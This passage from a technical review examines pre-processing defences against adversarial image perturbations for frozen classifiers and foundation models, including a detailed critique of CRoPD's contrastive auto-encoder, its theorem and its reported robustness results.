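If a trained pre-processor also protected other models, its developer could train it once and share it, as with a robust encoder. Norouzzadeh and colleagues say their pre-processor transferred "to some degree" to other classifiers, including some with different architectures.

Cann and colleagues explain partial transfer using earlier work that distinguishes two kinds of adversarial perturbation. Some exploit patterns in the data that predict the class, and different models trained on that data tend to rely on the same patterns. Others exploit the quirks of one model. A pre-processor can remove the shared patterns for every model, but if it learns from a single classifier, it also learns to correct quirks that other models don't have.

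Their measurements show how large this second part is. When they moved the CIFAR10 RTFE to another ResNet-18 that differed only in its random starting weights, clean accuracy fell from 75.9% to 58.9%, and accuracy at 8/255 fell from 49.9% to 37.7%. With a MobileNetV2 classifier, the figures were 44.5% and 27.4%. The undefended MobileNetV2 would classify more than 90% of clean images correctly, so few users would accept such a large loss of clean accuracy in exchange for this robustness.

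Training a pre-processor through several frozen classifiers at once improves both clean and adversarial accuracy. Cann and colleagues used up to six classifiers drawn from three architectures and tested the result on a fourth, VGG16. Clean accuracy rose with each classifier they added, while accuracy under attack at 8/255 stopped improving at about three classifiers.

They also moved an RTFE from a CIFAR100 classifier to a CIFAR10 classifier of the same architecture. Clean accuracy was 88.4% in the best of five runs, but it fell to 24.0% under perturbations of 4/255 and 5.8% under perturbations of 8/255.

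For comparison, Cann and colleagues built their own version of JATP and moved its pre-processor to ordinary classifiers. Clean accuracy stayed above 92%, but adversarial accuracy at 8/255 was at most 0.5%. They present this as a limitation of JATP, but they trained the classifier and pre-processor together from scratch, so the classifier could become robust without much help from the pre-processor. Zhou and colleagues' main version keeps the classifier frozen, and they tested it only on hardened models, so Cann and colleagues' result doesn't show how well it would protect an ordinary classifier.

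Zhou and colleagues also tried joint training, which produced a pre-processor that transferred slightly better to hardened classifiers than the main version did. It beat having no pre-processor in four of nine tests, but never by more than 0.8 points.

### Fine-tuning a generative purifier

Lin, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Training on Purification (AToP)*, improve a working purifier by fine-tuning it through the frozen classifier. Their best version adds Gaussian noise to the image, covers about a quarter of the image with small random patches, and then rebuilds it with a generator network. The noise and patches disrupt the attacker's perturbation, whatever attack produced it. Fine-tuning adds the classifier's loss, with a weight of 0.1, to the generator's original training loss.

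In Lin and colleagues' tests on CIFAR10, fine-tuning raised accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 from 59.6% to 72.9%. The best comparable adversarially trained classifier in their table scored 65.2%. They used 512 test images, so chance alone could move each of their own figures by about four points. Their attack used expectation over transformation (EOT) to deal with the random noise and patches.

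Fine-tuning can also restore clean accuracy. With a smaller classifier, clean accuracy rose from 84.2% to 90.0% because the loss penalises misclassified rebuilt images. Under PGD averaged over 20 random draws, with an l2 budget of 1.0, accuracy rose from 63.1% to 68.8%. Most of the protection in that test therefore came from the original purifier and its noise.

Lin and colleagues trained on one-step attacks to save computation. When they left out the noise and used only the patches, accuracy after fine-tuning was 92.0% under a one-step attack but 36.7% under 20 steps of PGD, with BPDA supplying the purifier's gradient. The generator had mostly learned to undo the kind of attack used in training.

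### The training cost

Freezing the large model saves less computation than it might seem. Suppose that one forward pass through it costs one unit. A full backward pass costs about two, one for the gradients that travel back towards the image and one for the gradients of the weights. An attack step needs the forward pass and the first half of the backward pass, which makes two units. With K attack steps for each update, the cost per image is

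- 2K + 3 units if the developer adversarially trains the large model itself
- 2K + 2 units if they train only a pre-processor in front of it.

With ten attack steps, training the large model takes 23 units of compute, and training a pre-processor through the frozen model takes 22, about 4% less. That excludes the pre-processor itself, which also has to run at every step. If each pass through it takes a tenth as much compute as a pass through the large model, it adds 2.3 units, bringing the total to 24.3, more than for training the large model.

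The memory saving is larger. With the common Adam optimiser and 32-bit numbers, training takes 16 bytes per parameter for the weight, its gradient and two running averages, or about 17.6 GB for the 1.1-billion-parameter DINOv2. A frozen copy needs only the 4.4 GB of weights. In both cases the developer must also store many intermediate results from the forward pass, because they are needed to compute the pre-processor's gradient.

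The length of training matters more than either saving. Schlarmann and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP for only two epochs on ImageNet, because the encoder already worked and needed only small changes. Cann and colleagues trained the RTFE for 60 epochs on a much smaller dataset. Sixty epochs on ImageNet with ten attack steps would take about 845 million forward-backward passes through the frozen model, compared with 28 million for the CLIP fine-tuning. Training through an ensemble of six models would multiply the 845 million by six.

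Lin and colleagues' one-step attack cuts the number of forward-backward passes per image from eleven to two, with the drawback described above. Training time also depends on the purifier. Generating 1,000 images and fine-tuning on them took 62 seconds with their generator network and 144 minutes with a diffusion model.

CeTaD, a plug-in defender from 2023, needs very little training data. It is meant for an operator who must respond quickly to a particular attack on a frozen model and has only a few clean and adversarial examples. The defender is a transformer, and its developers rely on its general pre-training to make up for the missing data. They concentrate on the one-shot case, with almost no adversarial examples. But a handful of examples from a known attack is still a fixed training set, which is the first of the two causes that Zhou and colleagues identified. An attacker who learns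 about the defender can compute new perturbations through it, and the operator would then have to collect new examples and retrain.

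## CRoPD: a robust auto-encoder trained without the foundation model

The pre-processors in the previous section learn from gradients that pass through the frozen model. A customer of a paid service can't get those gradients, and a user who can has to run the large model at every training step. *How to Enhance Downstream Adversarial Robustness* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) proposes CRoPD (Contrastive Robust Preprocessing Defense), a pre-processor that the user trains without the foundation model. It is an auto-encoder trained to rebuild the image and to give an attacked image nearly the same latent code as the clean one.

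### The three steps

With CRoPD in place, the system computes

answer = head( backbone( decoder( encoder(x) ) ) )

The user builds it as follows:

1. They take a pre-trained foundation model and leave its weights as they are.
2. They train the encoder and decoder on images from their own task. This step needs neither labels nor the foundation model.
3. They freeze the auto-encoder, place it in front of the foundation model and train a linear head on labelled images.

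Only step 3 uses the foundation model. Ordinary training of the head needs only the model's features, so a paid service that returns them would be enough. Since neither the auto-encoder nor the foundation model changes during this step, the user can compute the features of each training image once and store them. Liu and colleagues also try adversarial training of the head, which needs gradients through the whole system.

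In step 2, the user minimises

average of ‖decoder(encoder(x)) − x‖² + λ · L_con

The first term is the reconstruction error on clean images. It keeps the output close to an ordinary photograph, the only kind of input the backbone was trained on. L_con is the adversarial contrastive loss, defined below, and λ is its weight. The two terms conflict because an encoder that gives the same code to many slightly different images loses the detail that distinguishes them.

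Liu and colleagues set λ to 10 for CIFAR10, 1 for SVHN (photographs of house numbers), 0.2 for ImagenetTe (a ten-class subset of ImageNet) and 0.01 for CIFAR100. These values vary by a factor of a thousand, so a new user can't simply copy one. If they choose λ by robust accuracy, they have to attack the complete system, which again requires the foundation model.

### The masked auto-encoder

CRoPD's auto-encoder is a small version of ViT-MAE, a transformer that learns by filling in hidden parts of images. It divides the image into square patches, hides half of them and encodes the rest, and its decoder rebuilds the whole image. ViT-MAE normally hides patches at random, but CRoPD uses a fixed pattern, so the same image always gives the same output. An attacker therefore has no randomness to average over and can compute gradients through the auto-encoder directly.

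Liu and colleagues adapted the code for *Eliminating Adversarial Noise via Information Discard and Robust Representation Restoration* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2023). That defence uses complementary masks, each hiding what the other shows, to break up the spatial pattern of a perturbation before a denoiser restores the image.

A 32 by 32 image has 256 patches of 2 by 2 pixels. The encoder processes 128 of them and turns each into 192 numbers, so the latent code has 24,576 numbers, eight times as many as the image. The auto-encoder in ZO-AE-DS, by contrast, compressed each image into 192 numbers in total, so any protection CRoPD gives can't come from a narrow code. The encoder has eight layers and the decoder two. The whole pre-processor has 18 million parameters for small images and 83 million for ImagenetTe, compared with about 300 million for the foundation model, a large ViT-MAE.

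Training also uses a projector, which averages the latent values in groups of eight and passes the result through a two-layer network to produce a code of 128 numbers. L_con compares these short codes, while the decoder receives the full latent. Liu and colleagues report that comparing the full latents was ineffective.

### The adversarial contrastive loss

Contrastive learning trains a network to give similar codes to two versions of the same image and dissimilar codes to different images. L_con adapts the loss of SimCLR, a method that Chen, Kornblith and colleagues (2020), in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations*, developed for training image encoders without labels. SimCLR makes the two versions by cropping, recolouring and blurring the image at random. In CRoPD, the matching pair is a clean image and its adversarial version. The loss for image i is

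ℓ_i = −log [ exp( sim(z_i^adv, z_i)/τ ) / Σ_k exp( sim(z_i, z_k)/τ ) ]

and L_con is its average over the images. The symbols have the following meanings:

- z_i and z_i^adv are the codes of the clean image and its attacked version.
- sim is the cosine similarity, which runs from −1 for opposite directions to 1 for the same direction.
- τ is the temperature, which sets how much differences in similarity count. At τ = 0.5, a pair with similarity 1 adds about 7.4 times as much to the sum as a pair with similarity 0. At τ = 0.1, it adds about 22,000 times as much.
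- k runs over the negatives, which are all the other clean images in the batch and their attacked versions. CRoPD trains on CIFAR10 in batches of 32 images, so each image has 62 negatives.

The loss falls when the attacked code moves towards its own clean code, and also when the clean code moves away from the codes of other images, the negatives. Without the negatives, the projector could produce the same 128 numbers for every image. All matching pairs would agree perfectly, and the decoder could still rebuild the image from the full latent, but the system would be no more robust. *Toward a Geometrical Understanding of Self-supervised Contrastive Learning* (2022) notes that training on similarity alone often causes this collapse and that the other terms of a contrastive loss hinder it. The negatives also do some harm because CRoPD picks them without labels. On CIFAR10, about one in ten shows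 the same class as image i, and training pushes those codes apart too.

The attacked version should be the one within the budget that makes the loss largest. During training, Liu and colleagues approximate it with the fast gradient sign method, the one-step attack that Goodfellow and colleagues introduced:

x_adv = x + ε · sign(∇L_con)

The budget ε is 8/255 for small images and 4/255 for ImagenetTe. The attack needs no label, and its gradient passes only through the encoder and projector. Each update therefore takes two forward-backward passes through a small network. JATP and the RTFE must also run every attack step through the frozen classifier.

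CRoPD recomputes its attacks as the encoder changes, so it avoids training on a fixed set of adversarial examples, which is one cause of the robustness degradation effect. But each attack takes only one step, which may land far from the worst perturbation, and the auto-encoder may overfit to one-step attacks, as one of Lin and colleagues' purifiers did. A one-step attack also needs a suitable starting point, because the similarity between an image and itself is already at its maximum, where the gradient of the matching term is zero. CRoPD's training also crops, flips and recolours the images at random, which solves this problem if it treats the two copies of an image differently.

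### Why good reconstruction is not enough

A simpler approach would be to train the auto-encoder to rebuild clean images from attacked ones, as Gu and Rigazio did in 2014. Liu and colleagues' Proposition 1 states that an auto-encoder can reconstruct both clean and attacked images almost perfectly while the classification loss under attack is arbitrarily large. They prove it by constructing an example:

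- The data consist of a finite set of images, each at least 2ε from every other.
- The auto-encoder returns its input unchanged. Its error is zero on clean images. An attacked image lies at most ε from the clean one, so the squared error is at most ε², which can be as small as one likes.
- The classifier is almost certain of the correct label at each clean image, but gives that label almost no probability at any altered version within ε.

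Such a classifier is artificial, but frozen models can come close to it. PGD with a budget of 3/255 reduced the accuracy of an undefended DINOv2 to zero. An auto-encoder that returned those attacked images unchanged would have a mean squared pixel error of at most 0.00014 but would give no protection. This is because small errors grow from layer to layer, as Liao and colleagues measured. *Feature Losses for Adversarial Robustness* (2019) also describes this growth in ordinary denoising auto-encoders.

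The closest earlier method to CRoPD is an auto-encoder that *ARAE* (2020) introduces for novelty detection. A novelty detector of this kind trains on normal images only and flags any image that it reconstructs badly. Ordinary auto-encoders often reconstruct abnormal images well too, and ARAE uses adversarial training to make the latent code more meaningful. PGD first searches for the perturbation δ that moves the code as far as possible. The auto-encoder then learns to minimise

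‖decoder(encoder(x + δ)) − x‖² + γ · ‖encoder(x + δ) − encoder(x)‖²

The first term is the adversarial reconstruction error, and the second pulls the attacked code towards the clean one. *Adversarially Robust One-class Novelty Detection* (2021) points out that ARAE mainly aims to improve detection rather than robustness. It also objects that ARAE's evaluation compares the reconstruction with the clean image, which a deployed detector doesn't have.

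Liu and colleagues use ARAE as a baseline, with γ = 0.1, and describe its loss as adversarial reconstruction. But ARAE's second term also trains for robust codes, so comparing the two methods doesn't test reconstruction against feature robustness. Unlike ARAE, CRoPD uses negatives, measures angles instead of distances, usually gives the code term more weight, and trains on augmented images. If CRoPD does better, any of these differences could be the reason.

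### Theorem 1 and its proof

Theorem 1 connects L_con to the classification loss of the complete system:

average loss under attack − average loss on clean images ≤ M_C · √( 2 − 2τ( ln(M + 1) − L_con ) )

Here M is the number of negatives, and M_C is the fastest rate at which the classification loss can change with the latent code. A lower L_con makes the square root smaller. The left-hand side uses the attack that raises the classification loss most, computed with full knowledge of the auto-encoder, so the theorem is meant to cover an adaptive attacker.

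The proof has four steps:

1. The attack moves the latent code from z to z′. The decoder, backbone and head receive nothing else, and the loss changes by at most M_C for each unit of distance. It therefore rises by at most M_C · ‖z′ − z‖. Liu and colleagues write this step with probability distributions and the Wasserstein distance between them, but for an encoder without randomness that is simply the distance between two points.
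2. If both codes have length one, then ‖z′ − z‖² = 2 − 2·sim(z′, z). An average of square roots never exceeds the square root of the average, so the average distance is at most √(2 − 2·average similarity).
3. The same similarity appears in L_con. Let s_0 be the similarity of the matching pair and s_1 to s_M the similarities to the negatives. Rearranging the loss gives: average of s_0 = τ · ( average of ln( e^(s_0/τ) + … + e^(s_M/τ) ) − L_con ).
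4. The proof then replaces the average of the logarithm with ln(M + 1), on the grounds that it can't be smaller. The average similarity is therefore at least τ(ln(M + 1) − L_con), and inserting this into step 2 gives the theorem.

### A worked example

Suppose that τ is 0.5 and each image has 63 negatives, one more than in CRoPD's training on CIFAR10. Suppose also that training has succeeded completely: every attacked code equals its clean code, so the similarity is 1, and every negative is at right angles to the clean code, so the similarity is 0. Then

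L_con = −2 + ln(e² + 63) ≈ 2.254

√( 2 − 2 · 0.5 · (ln 64 − 2.254) ) = √( 2 − (4.159 − 2.254) ) ≈ 0.31

The attack doesn't move the code, so the true displacement is zero and the classification loss can't rise. The theorem still allows a rise of 0.31 · M_C. If M_C is 10, that is 3.1 nats, the unit of a loss computed with natural logarithms. A classifier that gives ten classes equal probability has a loss of ln 10, or 2.3 nats. So even after perfect training, the theorem doesn't rule out an attack that leaves the system worse than guessing.

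An M_C of 10 is also an optimistic assumption. Liu and colleagues assume that the loss is at most B for every code and label, and derive M_C = C · e^B, where C is the fastest rate at which the decoder's output changes with the code. Among ten classes, at least one always has a probability of 10% or less, so e^B is at least 10. If the classifier ever assigns one class a probability of 91%, some other class has a probability of 1% or less, and e^B is at least 100.

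Part of the slack comes from the denominator of L_con. Liu and colleagues define the loss with only the negatives in the denominator, as in the formula above, but their proof adds the matching pair, as SimCLR does. *Understanding Self-supervised Contrastive Learning through Supervised Objectives* (2025) derives the version without the matching pair and identifies it with an existing "decoupled" contrastive loss. In the example, the decoupled loss is −2 + ln 63, or about 2.143. With this value, the theorem gives the square root of −0.016, which is not a real number, so the theorem can't hold for the loss as Liu and colleagues define it. Replacing ln(M + 1) with ln M fixes the problem in this example, because the expression under the root becomes exactly zero, which gives the true displacement of zero.

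### Gaps between the theorem and the trained system

The largest problem is that the theorem's constant M_C includes the frozen model's sensitivity, which CRoPD's training does nothing to reduce. The rate at which the classification loss changes with the latent code depends on the decoder, the frozen model and the head. Liu and colleagues' derivation goes straight from the decoder's output to the logarithm of the class probability, and omits the rate at which the frozen model's class probability changes with the image. If an l2 change of length 0.3 in the image lowers the correct class's probability from 95% to 5%, the missing factor is at least 3.

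The decoder's rate C causes another difficulty. To show that C is finite, Liu and colleagues assume that the codes of any two images, including attacked ones, are at least l times as far apart as the images themselves, for some l > 0. This gives C = L/l, where L is the fastest rate at which the auto-encoder's output changes with its input. But CRoPD trains the encoder to bring attacked and clean codes together, which lowers l and raises C. A perturbation δ moves the code by at least l · ‖δ‖, so C times this displacement is at least L · ‖δ‖, however well training goes.

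An auto-encoder that reproduces clean images well has an L of about 1 or more. On a CIFAR10 image, a perturbation that changes every value by 8/255 has an l2 length of 1.7. With e^B at its minimum of 10, the theorem then allows a rise of at least 17 nats. The masking may also break the assumption. If the encoder uses only one fixed mask, a change confined to the hidden patches leaves the code unchanged, so l is zero. A better proof could use the decoder's maximum rate over the codes that occur, which doesn't depend on l, but no term in CRoPD's loss keeps that rate low.

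The theorem also assumes that L_con is computed on the code the decoder receives. In the trained system, L_con compares 128 projected numbers, while the decoder receives thousands of unprojected ones. Suppose the projector averages eight latent values, and an attack raises four of them by 1 and lowers the other four by 1. The average stays the same, so the attack doesn't raise L_con, but the latent has moved by √8, or about 2.8. Training can even lower L_con by making the projector insensitive to a perturbation that the encoder still passes to the decoder. An attacker who runs PGD through the complete system can search for such perturbations.

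Cosine similarity creates a similar gap even without the projector. It ignores the code's length, as Schlarmann and colleagues objected in the case of TeCoA, so an attack can move the code by changing its length without lowering the similarity. Step 2 of the proof is valid only for codes of length one, and the decoder's input can have any length.

Step 4 requires the similarities to average zero or more. Liu and colleagues cite "standard log-sum-exp bounds", but the standard lower bound, which *The NT-Xent loss upper bound* (Ågren, 2022) applies to SimCLR's loss, guarantees only that the logarithm is at least as large as its largest term. In the example, that term is 2, less than the 4.16 that the proof requires. The average can be negative for a single image if most of its negatives point away from it. Over all pairs in a batch of 64 codes, however, the average is never below −1/63, so this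 gap matters much less than the others.

A user also can't test the theorem by plugging in the training loss. The proof requires L_con under the attack that harms classification most, or an upper bound on L_con over all attacks within the budget. The training loss comes from a one-step attack, so it is neither of these and will usually be lower.

Proposition 1 doesn't fill these gaps. Its auto-encoder returns each image unchanged, so the code is the image itself. If the clean images are orthogonal to one another and ε is small, matching pairs have a similarity close to 1 and negatives close to 0. L_con is therefore about as low as in the worked example, yet the classification loss under attack is still unbounded. The example thus shows that a low contrastive loss, like a low reconstruction error, doesn't by itself limit the classification loss under attack. This doesn't contradict Theorem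 1, because M_C is infinite for such a classifier.

### What the theorem still explains

The frozen backbone receives only the decoder's output, which depends only on the latent code. If the encoder gave each attacked image exactly the same latent code as its clean version, the attack could not change the backbone's output, however sensitive the backbone was. An auto-encoder can therefore in principle protect a model that was not used to train it.

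When the latent does move, the change in the frozen model's output depends on the product of three factors: how far the latent moves, how much the decoder amplifies that movement, and how sensitive the frozen model is to the resulting change in the image. CRoPD directly trains only the first, and only through the projected code. The same auto-encoder should therefore protect a less sensitive model better.

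A linear head that acts directly on robust features inherits some of their robustness, as with FARE. *On Transfer of Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Downstream Tasks* proves a bound of this kind for any pre-training method. CRoPD places a decoder and the foundation model between the robust code and the head, so the result doesn't carry over unless there is a limit on how much the decoder and foundation model amplify a change in the code.

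A user with access to the weights can measure the missing quantities by attacking the complete system and recording how far the full latent and the decoder's output move. Zhou, Wang and colleagues did this when they found that a pre-processor had enlarged the perturbation. If the projected code barely moves but the decoder's output changes a lot, a low L_con is not evidence of robustness.

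## CRoPD's results and how far they can be trusted

Liu and colleagues attacked the complete system, including CRoPD's auto-encoder, and report large gains in robust accuracy on several datasets. But the robust accuracy they measured often differs between attacks, in one case by 38 percentage points, so the true size of the gains is uncertain.

### How Liu and colleagues tested it

The foundation model, a large ViT-MAE, takes images of 224 by 224 pixels, so the system enlarges small images after the auto-encoder processes them.

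Liu and colleagues used PGD to attack the auto-encoder, backbone and head together. PGD-10 takes ten steps of ε/5, and PGD-20 takes twenty steps of ε/10. In both cases the steps add up to 2ε per pixel, enough to cross the allowed range from −ε to +ε. The budget ε was 8/255 for the CIFAR datasets and 4/255 for ImagenetTe. Their list of budgets omits SVHN, for which they trained the auto-encoder at 8/255.

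The CRoPD evaluation also used AutoAttack on most of the datasets. AutoAttack runs several attacks and counts an image as robust only if all of them fail. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) uses it to rank more than 120 published models.

### Results with a frozen backbone

On CIFAR10 and ImagenetTe, the backbone kept its original weights. The "plain auto-encoder" below has CRoPD's architecture but trains on reconstruction error alone.

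| Dataset | Pre-processor | Clean (%) | PGD-20 (%) | AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 | None | 91.56 | 1.19 | 5.08 |
| CIFAR10 | Plain auto-encoder | 90.93 | 4.95 | 6.93 |
| CIFAR10 | ARAE | 87.96 | 7.73 | 13.44 |
| CIFAR10 | CRoPD | 79.31 | 40.31 | 66.05 |
| ImagenetTe | None | 96.89 | 21.57 | 1.69 |
| ImagenetTe | Plain auto-encoder | 92.30 | 47.88 | 30.62 |
| ImagenetTe | ARAE | 93.32 | 53.69 | 34.41 |
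| ImagenetTe | CRoPD | 83.84 | 54.80 | 60.68 |

Accuracy under any single attack is an upper limit on robust accuracy, so the lowest figure in each row gives the tightest limit. On CIFAR10, CRoPD's robust accuracy is at most 40.3%, regardless of its accuracy under AutoAttack. That is still far above ARAE's 7.7%, but CRoPD loses 12 points of clean accuracy in exchange.

On ImagenetTe, ARAE's accuracy is only one point below CRoPD's under PGD-20 and over nine points higher on clean images. CRoPD's advantage there depends on the AutoAttack results, in which ARAE's accuracy falls to 34.4% while CRoPD's is higher than it was under PGD-20.

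Liu and colleagues also tried the ready-made auto-encoder from the image generator Stable Diffusion. On CIFAR10, it cut clean accuracy to 66.6%, and accuracy under PGD-20 was only 7.7%. On ImagenetTe, it barely affected clean accuracy, but accuracy fell to 13.0% under AutoAttack. Adapting the backbone with LoRA gave almost no protection on either dataset.

On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, CRoPD scored 18.7% under PGD-20, compared with 16.6% for ARAE and 7.1% without a pre-processor. CRoPD's lead over ARAE is only 2.1 points, though Liu and colleagues call it a large margin.

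### The comparison with robust fine-tuning

Adversarially fine-tuning the whole backbone takes a lot of compute, so Liu and colleagues measured its accuracy only on a small task, distinguishing airplanes from cars in CIFAR10. They tested each system with ordinary training and with adversarial training. In the first three rows below, this training updates only the head.

| System | Ordinary: clean (%) | Ordinary: PGD-20 (%) | Ordinary: AutoAttack (%) | Adversarial: clean (%) | Adversarial: PGD-20 (%) | Adversarial: AutoAttack (%) |
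|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pre-processor | 99.5 | 19.1 | 2.1 | 97.3 | 65.8 | 45.3 |
| ARAE | 99.2 | 36.2 | 70.6 | 97.3 | 73.2 | 81.8 |
| CRoPD | 96.7 | 80.3 | 90.6 | 96.4 | 87.0 | 93.4 |
| No pre-processor, whole backbone fine-tuned | 99.4 | 64.5 | 21.0 | 99.3 | 95.4 | 96.4 |

Robust fine-tuning beats CRoPD by about three points on clean images and eight under PGD-20. Adversarial training of the head helps CRoPD, but it requires gradients, which customers of a paid service don't get. The percentages also look better than they would on a harder task, since a classifier that ignored the image would score 50% under any attack.

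This task gives the clearest evidence that the contrastive loss matters. With an ordinary head, accuracy under PGD-20 is 34.7% when the loss's weight λ is 0.1, 77.4% when it is 1, and 80.3% when it is 10. Clean accuracy falls from 99.0% to 96.7% over the same range, and nearly all of the drop occurs between λ = 0.1 and λ = 1.

The pattern also held with a second backbone, which Liu and colleagues pre-trained themselves using RoCL, a contrastive method. PGD-20 worked on this model, reducing the undefended system's accuracy to 0.7%. CRoPD raised accuracy under this attack to 71.6% with an ordinary head and 76.6% with an adversarially trained one, while robust fine-tuning of the backbone reached 71.8%. Liu and colleagues report no AutoAttack results for this backbone.

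### CIFAR100 and SVHN

For CIFAR100 and SVHN, Liu and colleagues first fine-tuned the backbone on clean images to adapt it to the data, so these results don't apply to a user who cannot change the weights.

| Dataset | Pre-processor | Clean (%) | PGD-20 (%) | AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR100 | None | 81.11 | 4.39 | 9.79 |
| CIFAR100 | ARAE | 76.02 | 47.86 | 23.54 |
| CIFAR100 | CRoPD | 80.14 | 56.59 | 18.25 |
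| SVHN | None | 99.85 | 30.33 | not reported |
| SVHN | Plain auto-encoder | 99.79 | 67.79 | not reported |
| SVHN | ARAE | 99.21 | 43.32 | not reported |
| SVHN | CRoPD | 99.78 | 95.22 | not reported |

CRoPD's 56.6% accuracy on CIFAR100 under PGD-20 is suspiciously high. Cann and colleagues adversarially trained a whole ResNet-18 on the same dataset and got 24.2% under a 20-step attack at the same perturbation budget. AutoAttack lowers CRoPD's accuracy to 18.3%, which is below ARAE's and about the same as the plain auto-encoder's 18.5%. On this evidence, the contrastive loss adds no robustness on CIFAR100.

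The SVHN result is even harder to believe. Published models that were adversarially trained on SVHN come nowhere near 95%:

- *Joint Adversarial Training* (2019) reports between 47.9% and 56.4% under PGD-20 with a budget of 8 grey levels.
- *Towards Compositional Adversarial Robustness* (2022) gives 53.3% under a 20-step attack and 44.2% under AutoAttack for a model trained with TRADES.
- *CIFS* (2021) reports 40.6% under AutoAttack for an adversarially trained ResNet-18 at 8/255, and 42.1% with its own improvement.

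Newer models may do better. But it's unlikely that an auto-encoder trained on one-step attacks, in front of a backbone fine-tuned only on clean images, would beat these models by almost 40 points.

The undefended system's results suggest a problem with the test. It kept 30.3% accuracy under PGD-20, whereas ordinary SVHN classifiers scored 0.3% in *Joint Adversarial Training* and 0.5% in *Towards Compositional Adversarial Robustness*. Its clean accuracy was also well above theirs, at 99.85% compared with 97.2% and 95.4%.

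Liu and colleagues may have measured SVHN accuracy on images that the system had already seen in training, which could explain the clean accuracy. They report 95.22% with a margin of error of ±0.16 points. At that accuracy, the usual 95% margin would be ±0.26 points for the 26,032 test images and ±0.15 for the 73,257 training images. Their other SVHN margins, under attack, also fit the size of the training set, while their CIFAR10 margins match the 10,000 test images. Alternatively, they may have computed the SVHN margins from the wrong number of images. Either way, the SVHN results need repeating before anyone relies on them.

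### Signs of a weak attack

These results show several of the warning signs that Athalye, Carlini and Wagner listed in 2018, and the signs suggest problems with both PGD and AutoAttack.

On CIFAR10, CRoPD kept 40.3% accuracy under PGD-20 but 66.1% under AutoAttack. AutoAttack should leave no more accuracy than PGD-20, since it includes a stronger form of PGD that adjusts its own step size. CRoPD's true robust accuracy is at most 40.3%, because PGD-20 reduced it to that level. The 66.1% figure would have put CRoPD ahead of the best models of its kind in late 2021, which scored around 60% according to *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021).

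PGD was too weak on other datasets. Hua (2024) notes in *Initialization Matters for Adversarial Transfer Learning* that a model without robust training has nearly zero accuracy under attack. Yet PGD-20 left the undefended system with 19% accuracy on the two-class task and 22% on ImagenetTe, where AutoAttack left about 2%.

PGD also ran for too few steps. Doubling the number of steps lowered CRoPD's accuracy on CIFAR10 from 48.0% to 40.3%, and the plain auto-encoder's accuracy on SVHN from 93.4% to 67.8%. More steps would probably lower both further. When Cann and colleagues tested their own pre-processor with 100 steps and five restarts, its accuracy barely changed.

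### Possible explanations

These signs don't prove that CRoPD masks gradients. Some of them appear even without a pre-processor, which suggests that they come from how Liu and colleagues ran the attacks.

A smaller budget in the AutoAttack runs, perhaps from a mistake in scaling the pixel values, would explain the CIFAR10 results. An undefended model fails under even tiny perturbations, so its accuracy would still be close to zero, while a partly robust system would keep much more. This matches the gaps between the two attacks, 4 points for the undefended system and 26 for CRoPD. CRoPD's 40.3% could then be roughly right. But if the same mistake affected the CIFAR100 runs, CRoPD's accuracy there at the full budget would be even lower than 18.3%.

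PGD may have performed poorly because the models were overconfident. If a two-class model scores the correct class 20 points above the other, the other class has a probability of about two in a billion. In 32-bit arithmetic, the correct class's probability then rounds to exactly 1, and the part of the gradient that would lower its score becomes zero. PGD loses much of the information it uses to find adversarial examples, even though they still exist.

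Overconfidence would also explain an odd result on the two-class task. Ordinary fine-tuning of the backbone on clean images raised accuracy under PGD-20 from 19% to 64%, but accuracy under AutoAttack was only 21%. The PGD-20 increase is not a plausible gain in robustness. An attacker can avoid the problem by targeting the difference between the class scores instead of the usual loss. AutoAttack includes attacks that do this, but they need at least four classes, so Liu and colleagues could not use them on this task.

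CRoPD could also cause some gradient masking of its own. It trains its encoder on one-step attacks, and a network can learn to resist these by making its gradients misleading near each training image, without becoming robust.

A few further tests would settle most of this:

- **Attack for longer.** The evaluator would run PGD with hundreds of steps, several random starts and a loss based on score differences.
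- **Combine the attacks.** Using the best attack for each image would give at most the lower of the two existing figures, and possibly much less.
- **Increase the budget.** At 128/255, accuracy should fall to the level of guessing.
- **Avoid gradients.** The evaluator would compare PGD with a search that uses only the model's outputs, and with images transferred from the undefended backbone.
- **Attack the features.** Pulfer and colleagues' feature attack doesn't use the head, so an overconfident head can't interfere with it.

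The evaluator should also check that both attacks use the same budget and that the images come from the test set. Croce and colleagues ask for this kind of adaptive attack when AutoAttack flags a score as possibly too high.

### How much data CRoPD needs

Liu and colleagues trained CRoPD on parts of CIFAR10's training set and chose a suitable λ for each size:

| Training images | λ | Clean (%) | PGD-10 (%) | PGD-20 (%) |
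|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.15 | 79.3 | 11.9 | 8.4 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 79.8 | 16.0 | 10.0 |
| 25,000 | 10 | 81.9 | 25.8 | 14.3 |
| 50,000 | 10 | 79.3 | 48.0 | 40.3 |

Most of the robustness appears only with the full dataset. Accuracy under PGD-20 almost triples between 25,000 and 50,000 images, with λ unchanged. It has not begun to level off, so more images might help further.

Liu and colleagues use this experiment to explain the weak results on CIFAR100, which has 500 training images per class, compared with 5,000 for CIFAR10. But the auto-encoder trains without labels, and both datasets have 50,000 training images in total. The experiment reduces the total number of images along with the number per class, so it can't show which of the two matters. If anything, having more classes should help the contrastive loss, because fewer of an image's negatives in each batch belong to its own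 class.

A user with few images could generate more. Liu and colleagues used a diffusion model to produce eight sets of 50,000 synthetic CIFAR10 images that varied in quality, and trained an auto-encoder on each set. They still trained the head on real labelled images. They measured quality in several ways, including the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which is lower when generated images resemble real ones more closely.

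Accuracy under PGD-10 ranged from 7.4% with the worst images to 31.8%, compared with 48.0% for real images and 2.8% with no defence. Liu and colleagues fit a straight line to the results and conclude that robustness improves with data quality. The results look more like a jump, because the four sets with an FID below 37 gave between 27% and 32%, in no clear order, while the four with an FID above 44 gave between 7% and 10%. A user may therefore need reasonably good images but gain little from improving them further. The test also required a diffusion model already trained on CIFAR10, and a user with few images may not have such a model for their own task.

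### Training cost

CRoPD took about half as long to train as robust fine-tuning, or less. Liu and colleagues estimate the following times on a single A100 GPU:

| Dataset | Auto-encoder (hours) | Head (hours) | CRoPD total (hours) | Ordinary fine-tuning (hours) | Robust fine-tuning (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR100 | 5.0 | 3.0 | 8.0 | 7.3 | 19.6 |
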